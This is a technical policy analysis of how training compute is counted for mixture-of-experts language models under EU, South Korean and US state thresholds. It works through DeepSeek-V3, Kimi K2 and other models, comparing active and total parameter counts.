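Monitoring tools often report the share of time a chip spends running any task. This number can be close to 100 per cent while utilisation is below 40 per cent, because a chip counts as busy when it copies data or waits for memory. During DeepSeek-V3's training, up to 20 of each chip's 132 processor blocks handled communication instead of the model's arithmetic.

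If DeepSeek's chips spent 10 per cent of each step waiting for one another and were busy for the other 90 per cent, putting 90 per cent into the formula would give 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 2.3 times the detailed count.

Chip makers' data sheets can cause an error of similar size because they often list the peak speed "with sparsity", which is twice the dense peak but applies only to matrices with a fixed pattern of zeros. An MoE model's experts use dense matrices, so the dense peak is the right one.

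The H100's 16-bit peak with sparsity is about 1,979 trillion operations per second, the same as its dense 8-bit peak, so an estimator who finds this number has to check which peak it refers to. The next table shows how the choice of peak changes the estimate for DeepSeek-V3's main run, with utilisation held at 40 per cent.

| Peak speed used | Trillion operations per second | Estimated training compute |
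|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, dense | 989 | 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 16-bit with sparsity, or 8-bit dense | 1,979 | 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 8-bit with sparsity | 3,958 | 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP |

The last estimate would wrongly put DeepSeek-V3 above the EU's 10^25 threshold for systemic risk.

### What the hours include

Reported chip hours can also differ in what they include. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists the NVIDIA H200 hours for each stage of training an MoE model. The list leaves out tests, retries, discarded runs and experimental branches. For the long-text stage, however, it counts all the time reserved on the cluster, including start-up and recovery after failures. That stage took 4,977 hours, compared with about 25,000 for the largest stage.

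The utilisation figure has to cover the same hours as the chip-hour count. If a developer reserves chips for 100 hours but trains for only 80 of them, at 40 per cent of peak speed, average utilisation over the 100 hours is 32 per cent. Multiplying the reserved hours by 40 per cent would overstate the compute by a quarter.

DeepSeek's hours exclude earlier research and experiments but include the later training stages. Extending DeepSeek-V3 to longer texts took 119,000 hours, enough for at most 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP at 16-bit speed. The earlier estimate of about 10^23 FLOP for these phases implies a utilisation of 24 per cent, which is plausible.

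Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning took another 5,000 hours. Even at full 8-bit speed, the chips could have performed only 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP in that time, less than 1 per cent of the compute for the main run. This upper limit doesn't depend on DeepSeek's token counts.

### What chip hours can rule out

The ceiling test can identify impossible totals, and it can sometimes show that a model is below a threshold without any information about its design. Training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million chip hours across all stages. At the chips' dense 16-bit peak, that gives a ceiling of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold for systemic risk. With 8-bit arithmetic, exceeding the threshold would have required the chips to average more than 50 per cent of their 8-bit peak, well over twice the share that DeepSeek or NVIDIA achieved with this model.

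Chip hours can also reveal large omissions. Suppose a developer reports 10^24 FLOP for a training run that used 10 million H100 hours, which implies utilisation of less than 3 per cent of the 16-bit peak. Either the chips spent much of the time on something else, the training was extremely inefficient, or the developer left much of the arithmetic out of the count. An inspector would have good reason to ask for the training logs.

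This check misses smaller errors. If DeepSeek had trained on 25 per cent more tokens than it reported in the same number of hours, utilisation would have been 49 per cent instead of 39, which is high for an MoE model but possible, especially with 8-bit arithmetic. The check also can't establish whether a count includes the extra prediction module, which adds 4 per cent, or whether it includes attention across the full text, which adds 12 per cent.

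If utilisation could be anywhere from 20 to 40 per cent, the highest estimate from chip hours is twice the lowest. For a run of 10 million H100 hours, the range is 7.1 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, based on the chip's peak 16-bit speed. Determining whether that run exceeded 10^25 FLOP requires the layer sizes and the number of training tokens.

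## What the rules and reporting standards tell developers to count

No rule now in force explicitly tells developers to use active parameters. An EU draft from April 2025 did, but the final guidelines, published in July 2025, dropped that wording and give no instructions for MoE models. Providers can still get the right count from the guidelines' general formula, which multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass. American state laws set a threshold for total compute and leave the counting method to the developer.

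### The EU draft and the final text

*Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, an April 2025 draft from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models, allowed providers of large transformer models to estimate training compute as 6PD. This is the 6ND formula with N replaced by P, which the draft defined as the "total number of model parameters active per forward pass". The draft also described compute as roughly proportional to parameters times training examples, and a footnote there repeated that "parameters" means active parameters.

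The European Commission's final *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include an annex on training compute. The annex offers the formula 6PD only for "some dense large language models" and defines P as the total number of parameters. The final version also drops the earlier footnote about active parameters.

| Subject | April 2025 draft | July 2025 guidelines |
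|---|---|---|
| Models that may use 6PD | Large transformer models | Some dense large language models |
| Meaning of P | Parameters active per forward pass | Total parameters |
| MoE models | An example of combining smaller models | Not mentioned in the annex |
| General formula | Passes × operations per full pass | The same |
| Tolerance | Approximations that change the result by less than 5 per cent are presumed valid | Any method, if the provider judges the estimate accurate to within 30 per cent |
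| Number formats | All operations count equally | The same |
| Calculations repeated to save memory | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Threshold for general-purpose models | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP |

The two changes to 6PD are consistent, because total and active parameters are essentially the same in a dense model. But anyone who copies the definition of P and overlooks the word "dense" will calculate 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 instead of about 3.9 × 10^24.

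The Commission said it raised the lower threshold because several of the draft's example models that had used less than 10^23 FLOP were unrepresentative, since academic groups and non-profits had trained them for research. It gave no reason for redefining P, either in the annex or in its *General FAQ*. It may have wanted to avoid the phrase "per forward pass", which could refer to a whole batch and would then include nearly all the experts. Or it may have decided to give a shortcut for the easy case and leave other designs to the general formula.

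### How the general formula applies to MoE models

Paragraph 131 of the guidelines defines training compute as the number of forward passes multiplied by the operations in a full pass (one forward and one backward pass). It doesn't define what a pass covers, but this doesn't affect the total as long as both factors use the same unit.

For DeepSeek-V3, a provider could treat every token as a pass. That makes 14.8 trillion passes of 250 billion operations each, or 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If a pass is instead a full batch of 15,360 texts with 4,096 tokens each, the run has about 235,000 passes of 1.6 × 10^19 operations, which also gives 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Experts that the router didn't choose for a token perform no operations on it, so the formula gives a count based on active parameters even though it doesn't mention them.

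The margin of error also supports counting only the parameters used on each token. The Commission accepts any method if the estimate is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate within 30 per cent of the reported figure. An overestimate meets this condition only if it is less than about 1.4 times the true value. Even Mixtral, the least sparse of the large models compared earlier, stores 3.6 times as many parameters as it uses on each token, so counting all of them would exceed the margin.

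Counting six operations per active parameter per training token is usually accurate enough. For DeepSeek-V3, this shortcut gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A margin of 30 per cent either way runs from 2.3 to 4.3 × 10^24, which includes the full count of 3.9 × 10^24. The estimate would be too low by more than that margin if DeepSeek had trained the same model mainly on texts longer than about 8,800 tokens, because the comparisons between tokens alone would add more than 30 per cent.

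The draft's 5 per cent covered approximations, whereas the 30 per cent applies to the whole estimate and allows for providers who have to make it before training ends. DeepSeek could have used the 5 per cent to leave out the routers, but not the comparisons between tokens, which account for 12 per cent of the operations.

A 30 per cent margin around any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP includes the 10^25 threshold. The annex has no rule for such cases, but it requires providers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. For an MoE model, a useful record would include the active parameter count and how the provider obtained it.

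### Models built from smaller models

The draft mentioned MoE only as a technique for "combining a number of smaller models", and it told providers to include the compute used to train the original models. That description doesn't fit DeepSeek-V3, which had no original models to include because its experts started untrained and learned together. Treating each expert as a small model would still give the right answer, because the compute spent on an expert depends on the tokens it processed, and the experts in a layer process k × D tokens in total.

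The description does fit some MoE models. A developer can take a trained dense model, copy its feed-forward block several times to create the experts, and continue training. Suppose the dense model has 1 billion parameters, two thirds of them in feed-forward blocks, and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, which took 6 × 10^21 FLOP. The developer makes eight experts per layer, routes each token to two of them, and trains on another trillion tokens. The new model has 1.67 billion active parameters, so the second stage takes 1.0 × 10^22 FLOP, for a total of 1.6 × 10^22. The developer counts the first stage only once, even though all eight experts started from the same weights.

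The final guidelines no longer mention MoE in this rule, but they still apply it to models made by merging, averaging or starting from existing weights. The Frontier Model Forum similarly treats separately trained models as one model, and counts all their computation, if the developer combines them and trains the result further.

### The size test in footnote 13

The Commission limits 6PD to large models because the formula omits the compute used to compare tokens with each other. Under footnote 13 of the guidelines, a dense transformer is large if it has far more parameters than a twelfth of its input length in tokens. In practice, this test excludes no language models, because even small ones have millions of parameters and a twelfth of a 131,072-token input is about 11,000.

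The condition in Kaplan and colleagues' scaling-law paper, which the guidelines cite for 6PD, is instead that the text must be much shorter than 12 times the model's width. A model with a width of 4,096 rightly fails this test on texts of 131,072 tokens, where 6PD would miss nearly three quarters of the arithmetic, but it easily passes the test as the footnote words it.

The same error was in the draft and wasn't corrected after the consultation. (The final footnote also refers readers to a footnote 16 that doesn't exist; the reference is in footnote 14.) The error's practical effect should be limited, since a provider who knows that 6PD is far too low can't claim to be within the 30 per cent margin.

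Footnote 13 also describes 6PD as the compute outside the embeddings, while the main text defines P as all the parameters. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding and output tables, while Hoffmann and colleagues later included both. By that paper's formulas, a model with 24 layers, a width of 1,024 and a vocabulary of 50,257 has 327 million active parameters without the two tables and 430 million with them. Adding just the output table, the only one of the two used in multiplications, gives 379 million. The difference is negligible in large models.

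### What the guidelines include and exclude

In a report to the Commission, all operations count equally, whatever their number format. DeepSeek's weighted figures would therefore be unsuitable, because they treat a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one.

Calculations repeated to save memory don't count. The hardware-based formula in the guidelines includes "GPU utilisation" without specifying which kind, but this exclusion means the provider needs to use model FLOPs utilisation, which is based on required operations. The exclusion doesn't mention padding.

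The worked examples in the guidelines use a chip speed of 50 per cent of peak, which can be much too high for an MoE model. Applying that figure to the 5.0 million H100 hours that Meta reported for Llama 4 Scout gives 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the 4.1 × 10^24 estimated from active parameters. A provider can avoid this problem by measuring the utilisation of its chips.

In another example, the Commission counted repeated data each time the model trained on it. The model trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, so the Commission entered about 10 trillion tokens in the formula.

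For the 10^25 FLOP threshold, providers also have to count the forward passes used to generate training data that isn't publicly accessible, including data they later discard. Erdil notes that a forward pass takes two operations per active parameter for each token. If a provider generates 10 trillion tokens with a model like DeepSeek-V3 and keeps only 1 trillion, it still has to count all 10 trillion, which adds 7.4 × 10^23 FLOP, excluding comparisons between tokens. If it used total parameters instead of active ones, the data alone would come to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP and exceed the threshold.

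The count also excludes items such as evaluations, failed experiments, the training of a parent model used for distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and the training of auxiliary models like reward models. It does include the training of DeepSeek-V3's extra prediction module, because the error in the module's predictions also changed the main model's weights, and the guidelines include any compute that directly contributes to updating them.

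### Where the law asks for parameters

The AI Act also uses parameter counts. Recital 98, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes models with "at least a billion of parameters" and a large amount of training data as general-purpose. It doesn't distinguish active from total parameters, so a model with 500 million active and 5 billion total parameters could fall above or below the line, depending on which are counted. The Commission avoided most of this problem by converting the recital's parameter count into a compute threshold.

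Annexes XI and XII of the Act require providers to document the number of parameters for the authorities and for companies that build on the model. Annex XIII sets out the criteria for the Commission to designate a model as posing systemic risk. Paul Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* explains that these include the number of parameters, the size of the data set and the training compute. None of the three annexes specifies whether to count active or total parameters.

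The *Model Documentation Form*, part of the EU's voluntary code of practice, has a field for the total number of parameters but none for active ones. The table shows how the main figures for DeepSeek-V3 would look in the form, rounded as far as the form allows. The last row uses the form's example task, generating 100,000 tokens.

| Field | Version for the AI Office | Version for national authorities |
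|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 6.7 × 10^11 | 500 billion to 1 trillion |
| Active parameters | No field | No field |
| Training tokens | 1.5 × 10^13 | 1 × 10^13 |
| Training compute | 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| Training time | Days, and 1 × 10^5 H800 days | Range of months |
| Compute for the example task | About 7.4 × 10^15 FLOP | The same |

A national official who put these figures into 6PD would get 3 to 6 × 10^25 FLOP, or 30 to 60 times the reported compute, and the provider would appear to have left out most of its training. The official could check this using the last row, because dividing 7.4 × 10^15 by 100,000 tokens and two operations per parameter gives 37 billion, the active parameter count. But the official would have to know to do this, and a different example task might not allow it. Providers can also mention active parameters in the form's free-text description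 of the design, and those with MoE models have good reason to do so.

Rounding chip time makes another check less useful. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 116,000 chip-days, but the form requires only one significant figure, and 1 × 10^5 covers anything from 95,000 to 150,000. At the chips' dense 16-bit peak, that range gives a ceiling on training compute between 8.1 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The ceiling calculated from the exact hours is just below the systemic-risk threshold, but a reader with only the rounded figure can't tell whether it is above or below.

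Providers of open-source models that don't pose systemic risk can be exempt from this documentation. For many open MoE models, the compute count therefore also determines whether the provider has to supply these figures.

### Revisions and enforcement

The European Commission's publication page listed only the July 2025 edition on 1 May 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law-firm update from 30 July, dates the guidelines to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another. But it most likely refers to the 2025 text, because it describes the same 10^23 threshold and the July date is exactly a year after the original publication. It mentions no new rule for MoE models.

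The guidelines describe how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, but they aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to continue them, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. A provider unsure how to count compute for an unusual design could raise the question in those discussions.

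The Act also lets the Commission set out measurement methods in a delegated act, which is binding secondary legislation. If there is no such act, the documentation form tells providers to describe their own method. A delegated act could restore the draft's reference to active parameters, preferably changing "per forward pass" to "per token".

### Industry and research standards

The Frontier Model Forum has no rule on whether to count active or total parameters either. Its brief limits the error from approximations to 5 per cent, which allows a developer to ignore the routers. For DeepSeek-V3, however, the error in 6 × N_active × D exceeds that limit, so the developer would have to add the compute used to compare tokens. The same estimate is acceptable under the EU's 30 per cent margin.

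The Forum's hardware-based method is much looser. It multiplies chip-days by peak speed and leaves out utilisation, so the result is an upper bound. For DeepSeek-V3's main run it gives 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about 2.6 times DeepSeek's own count. The Forum suggests using this method for initial assessments, to identify which models need a more precise count.

Outside researchers who estimate compute are more explicit about MoE models. Epoch AI tells its estimators to count only the active experts. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the carbon emissions of training from public model records, also uses active parameters per token and adds a correction for routing.

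The main disagreement is over work that the chips perform but the model doesn't require. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, want developers to count everything that goes into developing a model, except resources that others provide for free and work done only to reduce risks to society. They argue that the Forum's exclusions, including those for recomputation and discarded branches, would let developers hide substantial parts of their work. They would also count multiplications by zero that result from sparsity, because the hardware performs them and sparsity often improves the model.

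The argument for counting discarded branches is convincing, because a developer who trains ten versions and releases the best one has benefited from all ten runs. The argument is weaker for recomputation, which produces the same numbers again and leaves the model unchanged. Leaving recomputation out also has a limited effect on the count, since repeating the whole forward pass adds only a third to the required operations.

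The rule could matter more for models with zeroed weights. In the earlier example with 10 billion weights, three quarters of them fixed at zero from the start, Casper and colleagues would count the 6.0 × 10^22 FLOP that ordinary chips perform instead of the 1.5 × 10^22 required. But their approach wouldn't mean using total parameters to count compute for MoE models, because the chips normally never multiply a token by the weights of experts that the token doesn't use.

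They also propose that developers submit itemised reports that auditors can check. If developers listed recomputation separately, regulators could include or exclude it without asking for a new count.

### South Korea, California and New York

South Korea's threshold of 10^26 FLOP applies to cumulative training compute. The decree implementing its AI Basic Act took effect with the Act, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The counting details are in a further notice on safety duties and its accompanying guidelines. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes three methods in the guidelines: theoretical estimates, empirical or statistical estimates, and hardware logs. The description doesn't specify which parameters the theoretical method uses for an MoE model.

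The notice was still a proposal on 24 August 2026, when BSA, a software industry group, asked the science ministry to postpone it until work on revising the Act was complete (*「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서*, 2026). The counting rules could therefore still change.

California and New York define frontier models by a total of 10^26 operations. California's definition includes integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so a developer can't lower the count by switching number formats. Neither definition contains a formula, a margin of error or a rule on MoE models. A count based on an MoE model's total parameters would be a poor fit for either law, because most of the operations it includes never take place.

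The lack of detail matters more for recomputation. If an MoE model requires 8 × 10^25 operations and the developer repeats the whole forward pass to save memory, the chips perform about 1.07 × 10^26. The EU's guidelines would exclude the repeated pass, but it is unclear under the two state definitions whether the model has crossed their threshold.

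## Whether sparse architectures lead to low figures

Sparse models often have low compute figures for their size. Kimi K2, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32.6 billion of them on each token. Its technical report, *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025), says it was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, so its training compute under the formula is 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. That is less than a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

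For most models, a count that looks suspiciously low is still about right and doesn't miss much of the work the chips performed. Developers also gain nothing from the rules' wording on total parameters, though it might seem to let them pick whichever parameter count favors them. But sparse models do get more capability from each operation, so they can be more capable than their compute suggests.

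### What an active-parameter count leaves out

The full count for DeepSeek-V3, including the extra prediction module, is about 260 billion operations per token on texts of 4,096 tokens. The table shows how much each counting choice changes that figure.

| Choice | Change in billion operations per token | Change from the full count |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the routers | −0.6 | −0.2% |
| Leave out the output layer | −6 | −2% |
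| Count the input embedding table | +6 | +2% |
| Leave out the extra prediction module | −9 | −3% |
| Leave out comparisons between tokens | −31 | −12% |
| Count comparisons across the full text | +31 | +12% |
| Add padding at a capacity factor of 1.25 | +31 | +12% |
| Add padding at a capacity factor of 2 | +123 | +47% |

If a developer makes every choice that lowers the figure, the count is 213 billion operations per token, or 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP for the main training run. Every choice that raises it, apart from padding, brings the count to 297 billion, or 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The full count is 22 per cent above the lower figure and 12 per cent below the higher one, so either would be within the EU's 30 per cent margin.

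Most of the spread comes from attention, which dense models also have, and very little comes from the routers, which only MoE models need. Attention also varies between MoE models. Kimi K2 has half as many attention heads as DeepSeek-V3, so on texts of the same length the comparisons between tokens would add about 8 per cent to its active-parameter estimate and 14 per cent to DeepSeek-V3's.

Padding alone could exceed the margin, but only if the developer reports executed operations. Leaving out the comparisons could also exceed it if a model trains mainly on long texts, in which case the developer should include them. Switching to total parameters would make the figure too high. For DeepSeek-V3, it gives about 15 times the full count.

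### Whether the rules invite low figures

The EU guidelines define P in the formula 6PD as total parameters, but only for dense models. If Moonshot AI applied that definition to Kimi K2, it would report 9.7 × 10^25 FLOP, 32 times the estimate based on active parameters. The definition would also rank models in the wrong order. A dense model with 405 billion parameters trained on the same tokens would come to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, less than half of Kimi K2's figure, even though training it would take 12 times as much arithmetic.

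The mention of total parameters doesn't give developers a way to report less compute. Developers of MoE models get a lower figure by using the active count, which is also the correct one. If they misread the rule and used the total count, they would report more.

Sparse architectures do leave room for low figures, depending on what a developer counts as "active" and how it calculates the number. Moonshot AI's newer model, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters. The launch announcement, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), describes it as "effectively activating 16 out of 896 experts". Multiplying the total by that share gives 50 billion active parameters. But the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 104 billion, as does *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a paper that examines the released configuration. As with DeepSeek-V3, the share of experts is a poor guide to the active count.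 If the model had trained on 20 trillion tokens, 50 billion active parameters would give 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP and 104 billion would give 1.2 × 10^25, on opposite sides of the EU threshold. A similar twofold error could arise with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has 8 billion active parameters for reading a prompt and 16 billion for generating text.

A compute figure could also be too low if the average active parameter count isn't measured. If the developer of a model like LongCat-Flash reported the lowest active count instead of the average, the true figure would be 45 per cent higher than the reported one. That error is outside the EU's margin, but an outsider couldn't detect it without a log of the training run.

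Undocumented assumptions can also lower a figure. A developer who works from chip hours can halve the result by assuming 20 per cent utilisation instead of 40. One who works from the architecture can omit a training stage or the compute used to generate training data. Kimi K2's developers, for example, used a language model to rephrase some of the training texts. If a model of Kimi K2's size rephrased 1 trillion tokens, generating the new text alone would take 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP. That adds only 2 per cent to the total, but a reader should be able to see whether the developer included it.

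### More capability from each operation

A correct compute count can still mislead about a model's capability. Compute thresholds are a rough guide to capability only if models trained with similar compute are similarly capable. Several research teams have tested whether this holds for MoE models.

In an early large comparison, Artetxe and colleagues trained six dense models and four MoE models on 300 billion tokens each, then estimated how much compute each design needed to reach the same result. MoE models matched dense models trained with 8 to 16 times as much compute on text from the same sources as the training data, and 2 to 4 times as much on text from other sources. The largest MoE model averaged 75.0 per cent on six language tests without being given examples. A dense model with 13 billion parameters averaged 74.2 per cent, despite using nearly 1.5 times as much training compute.

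Abnar and colleagues held the training budget fixed and varied the share of experts that each token skips. When they let the total size grow, sparser models predicted text better at every budget they tried. The best models stored more parameters but used fewer per token, and the saving paid for more training tokens. They summarise the pattern in a formula for the prediction error, or loss:

L = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + d/((1 − S)^δ × N^γ) + e

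Here N is the total number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and S the share of experts a token skips. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. Because the formula for the loss uses total parameters while compute depends on active parameters, a model can improve without its compute figure rising. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) fits a formula of the same form to new training runs and finds the same trend at five budgets.

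Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company that develops its own MoE models, measured the advantage over dense models directly. Their paper, *Towards Greater Leverage*, defines efficiency leverage as the compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss, divided by the compute an MoE model needs to reach the same loss. They trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters, and first searched for the best batch size and learning rate for each design so that the settings would not favour either. To isolate the effect of sparsity, they kept the arithmetic per token constant and varied the number of experts from 2 to 256. Loss fell each time they reduced the share of experts in use, down to 0.8 per cent, the lowest share they tried.

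For a budget of 10^22 FLOP and experts of the best size, their fitted formula comes to roughly

leverage ≈ (A + 0.016)^−0.65

where A is the share of experts that each token uses. At 3.1 per cent, the leverage is about seven. The exponent gets stronger by 0.076 with every tenfold increase in compute, so the predicted advantage grows with scale.

Tian and colleagues then tested the prediction on a larger pair of models. Ling-mini-beta has 17.5 billion parameters and uses 0.85 billion per token, while the dense model has 6.1 billion. After training on the same 1 trillion tokens, the MoE model had a lower loss and did slightly better on a set of other tests. By the formula 6ND, training took 5.1 × 10^21 FLOP for the MoE model and 3.7 × 10^22 for the dense one. The study's absolute budgets need some care, because it defines operations per token as those of a single forward pass, which taken literally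 would leave out the backward pass. This does not affect the ratio between the two designs, since the definition is the same for both.

Kimi K2's developers compared MoE models that all used eight routed experts per token, plus one shared expert, but differed in their total number of experts. To reach the same loss, models that used one routed expert in 8, 16 and 32 needed 1.69, 1.39 and 1.15 times as much compute, respectively, as a model that used one in 48. Each doubling of the number of experts reduced the compute needed by about a sixth. Because of these results, the team gave Kimi K2 384 routed experts per layer, compared with 256 in DeepSeek-V3. The team also halved the number of attention heads so that long texts would take less compute to process. Kimi K2 has 54 per cent more total parameters than DeepSeek-V3 and 12 per cent fewer active parameters.

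The largest of these studies by number of runs, and one of the most recent, is by Li, Rothermel and colleagues. They found that models kept improving up to the highest ratio they tested, with 128 times as many parameters in the experts as each token used. To check whether the gain came merely from dividing the feed-forward block into smaller pieces, they split the block but kept all the pieces active, and the models got worse. The gain therefore seems to come from the additional stored parameters.

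Theory offers less support. Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026), in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, derives an upper limit on the error of an idealised MoE model. The limit falls with the number of active parameters at the same rate as in a dense model, and adding experts mainly changes the constants. That would make active parameters a fair guide to capability as well as to arithmetic. But the limit covers the worst case, and Zoubeirou a Mayaki says any larger gains in practice must come from experts specialising in ways the analysis doesn't capture. The experiments repeatedly show such gains, so they should carry more weight than the theory.

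### Where the gains shrink

The size of the advantage varies. In the study by Li, Rothermel and colleagues, MoE models with 10 or 20 million active parameters did not beat dense ones. Training those small models on 5 to 20 times more data brought their results close to those of the larger models, so they had probably been undertrained.

The evidence conflicts for larger training runs. Artetxe and colleagues found that the advantage of MoE models narrowed from a factor of about four, for dense models trained with 2 to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, to about two at 3 × 10^22. Tian and colleagues predict that it widens. The older result may partly reflect the set-up. Artetxe and colleagues gave both designs the same training settings, which they concede may not suit MoE models, and Tian and colleagues later found that MoE models do better with larger batches and slightly lower learning rates. The older study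 also trained every model on 300 billion tokens, regardless of size. Tian and colleagues' fits imply that an MoE model trained with 10^22 FLOP should see about 1.8 times as many tokens as a dense model trained with the same compute. The newer study is better designed, but its main experiments stopped at 3 × 10^20 FLOP, about one ten-thousandth of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. A factor of seven is therefore not established for models near the thresholds.

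Very sparse models may also gain less from becoming even sparser. In the formula above, halving the share of experts in use multiplies the leverage by 1.46 when the share starts at 12.4 per cent, but by 1.29 when it starts at 3.1 per cent. Kimi K2's experiments show no such decline, though they covered a narrower range.

Memory sets another limit. When Abnar and colleagues fixed the total number of parameters, the best model was often not the sparsest, because a smaller model that also uses few of its parameters does too little computation on each token. Communication between chips matters too. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* argues that the best design for a given number of operations need not be the best for a given set of chips. Moonshot AI tested models with one active expert in 64 but chose one in 48 for Kimi K2, citing the more complex infrastructure that sparser models need.

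Finally, better text prediction doesn't improve performance equally on every task. Abnar and colleagues found that sparser models did worse on reading comprehension than denser ones with the same loss. The gap might arise because sparser models do less computation per token when they answer. In the same experiments, letting the models write out their reasoning helped MoE models more than dense ones.

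Early MoE models performed poorly after fine-tuning, which trains a model further on a specific task. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fine-tuning lowered the score of Artetxe and colleagues' 207-billion-parameter MoE model from 70.5 to 42.2 per cent, while the score of the comparable dense model, with 1.3 billion parameters, rose from 58.4 to 74.1 per cent. The team used the same fine-tuning method for both and suggests that MoE models may need a different one.

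### Recent models and the thresholds

The next table compares recent MoE models with a dense model the size of Meta's largest Llama 3. The figures for SK Telecom's A.X K2 come from *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). Those for DeepSeek-V4-Pro come from *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, in the newsletter genaiassembling, and are less certain. A dash means the table uses no token count for that model. Calculating the last column requires only the active parameter count.

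| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | 6 × active × tokens | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 45 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 51 trillion |
| A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 8.5 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 | 51 trillion |
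| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 748 billion | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10^24 | 104 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | – | – | 34 trillion |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | – | – | 16 trillion |
| Dense comparison | 405 billion | 405 billion | – | – | 4.1 trillion |

All four models with a token count fall below half the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk, but they aren't weak. In July 2025, Kimi K2 ranked fifth among all models and first among open ones on LMSYS Arena, where users vote on models' answers, though it had only about 3,000 votes. A dense model with 405 billion parameters would have passed the threshold after 4.1 trillion tokens, about a quarter of what Kimi K2 trained on.

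The 10^26-operation thresholds in California, New York and South Korea are further away. A.X K2 is part of a South Korean national programme for domestic AI, and its estimated training compute is about a sixtieth of South Korea's threshold.

However, sparse designs don't keep every large model below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Kimi K3 uses three times as many parameters per token as Kimi K2. If its developers trained it on only as many tokens as Kimi K2, the formula would give 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and the compute for later training stages or for comparisons between tokens could push the total past 10^25. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would reach 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP if trained on the 45 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used for V4.1-Flash. Developers have used some of the compute that sparsity saves to train larger models, so the biggest sparse models may cross the threshold even when their compute is counted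 correctly.

Sparsity is also only one way to get more from each operation. Moonshot AI claims that Kimi K3 uses compute about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2, and attributes the gain to its architecture, training methods and data. K3 uses one in 56 of its routed experts, compared with one in 48 for K2. The trend in Kimi K2's experiments suggests that this change should save only about 4 per cent of the compute. The trend may not apply to K3's new expert design, but if the company's claim is right, most of the improvement probably came from changes other than the increase in sparsity.

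*A.X K2 Technical Report* similarly credits better data processing for gains of more than 30 percentage points on some tests over the company's previous model, which had trained on more tokens. A rule that corrected only for sparsity would not account for such gains.

### Possible remedies

The easiest change is to have developers report active and total parameters side by side. This takes them little effort and would avoid the confusion officials face when a form lists only total parameters. But it doesn't change which models fall under the rules, and the two numbers together still don't measure capability well. Tian and colleagues point out that neither is reliable on its own, and lookup tables make total parameters even harder to interpret. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash stores more parameters than DeepSeek-V3 and uses fewer than half as many per token, but neither fact shows which model is stronger.

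A more ambitious option is to convert each model's compute into a dense equivalent, the compute that a dense model of the same quality would have needed. This addresses the problem directly, and efficiency leverage already provides a definition, but the conversion factor is hard to choose. The next table applies several factors to DeepSeek-V3's full count of 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Factor | Basis | Dense equivalent of DeepSeek-V3 |
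|---|---|---|
| 2 | Largest models of Artetxe and colleagues | 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 2.5 | DeepSeekMoE, an earlier model with 2.8 billion active parameters that matched a dense one with 7 billion | 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 7 | Ling-mini-beta | 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 12 | Tian and colleagues' formula, extended to DeepSeek-V3's design and budget | 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP |

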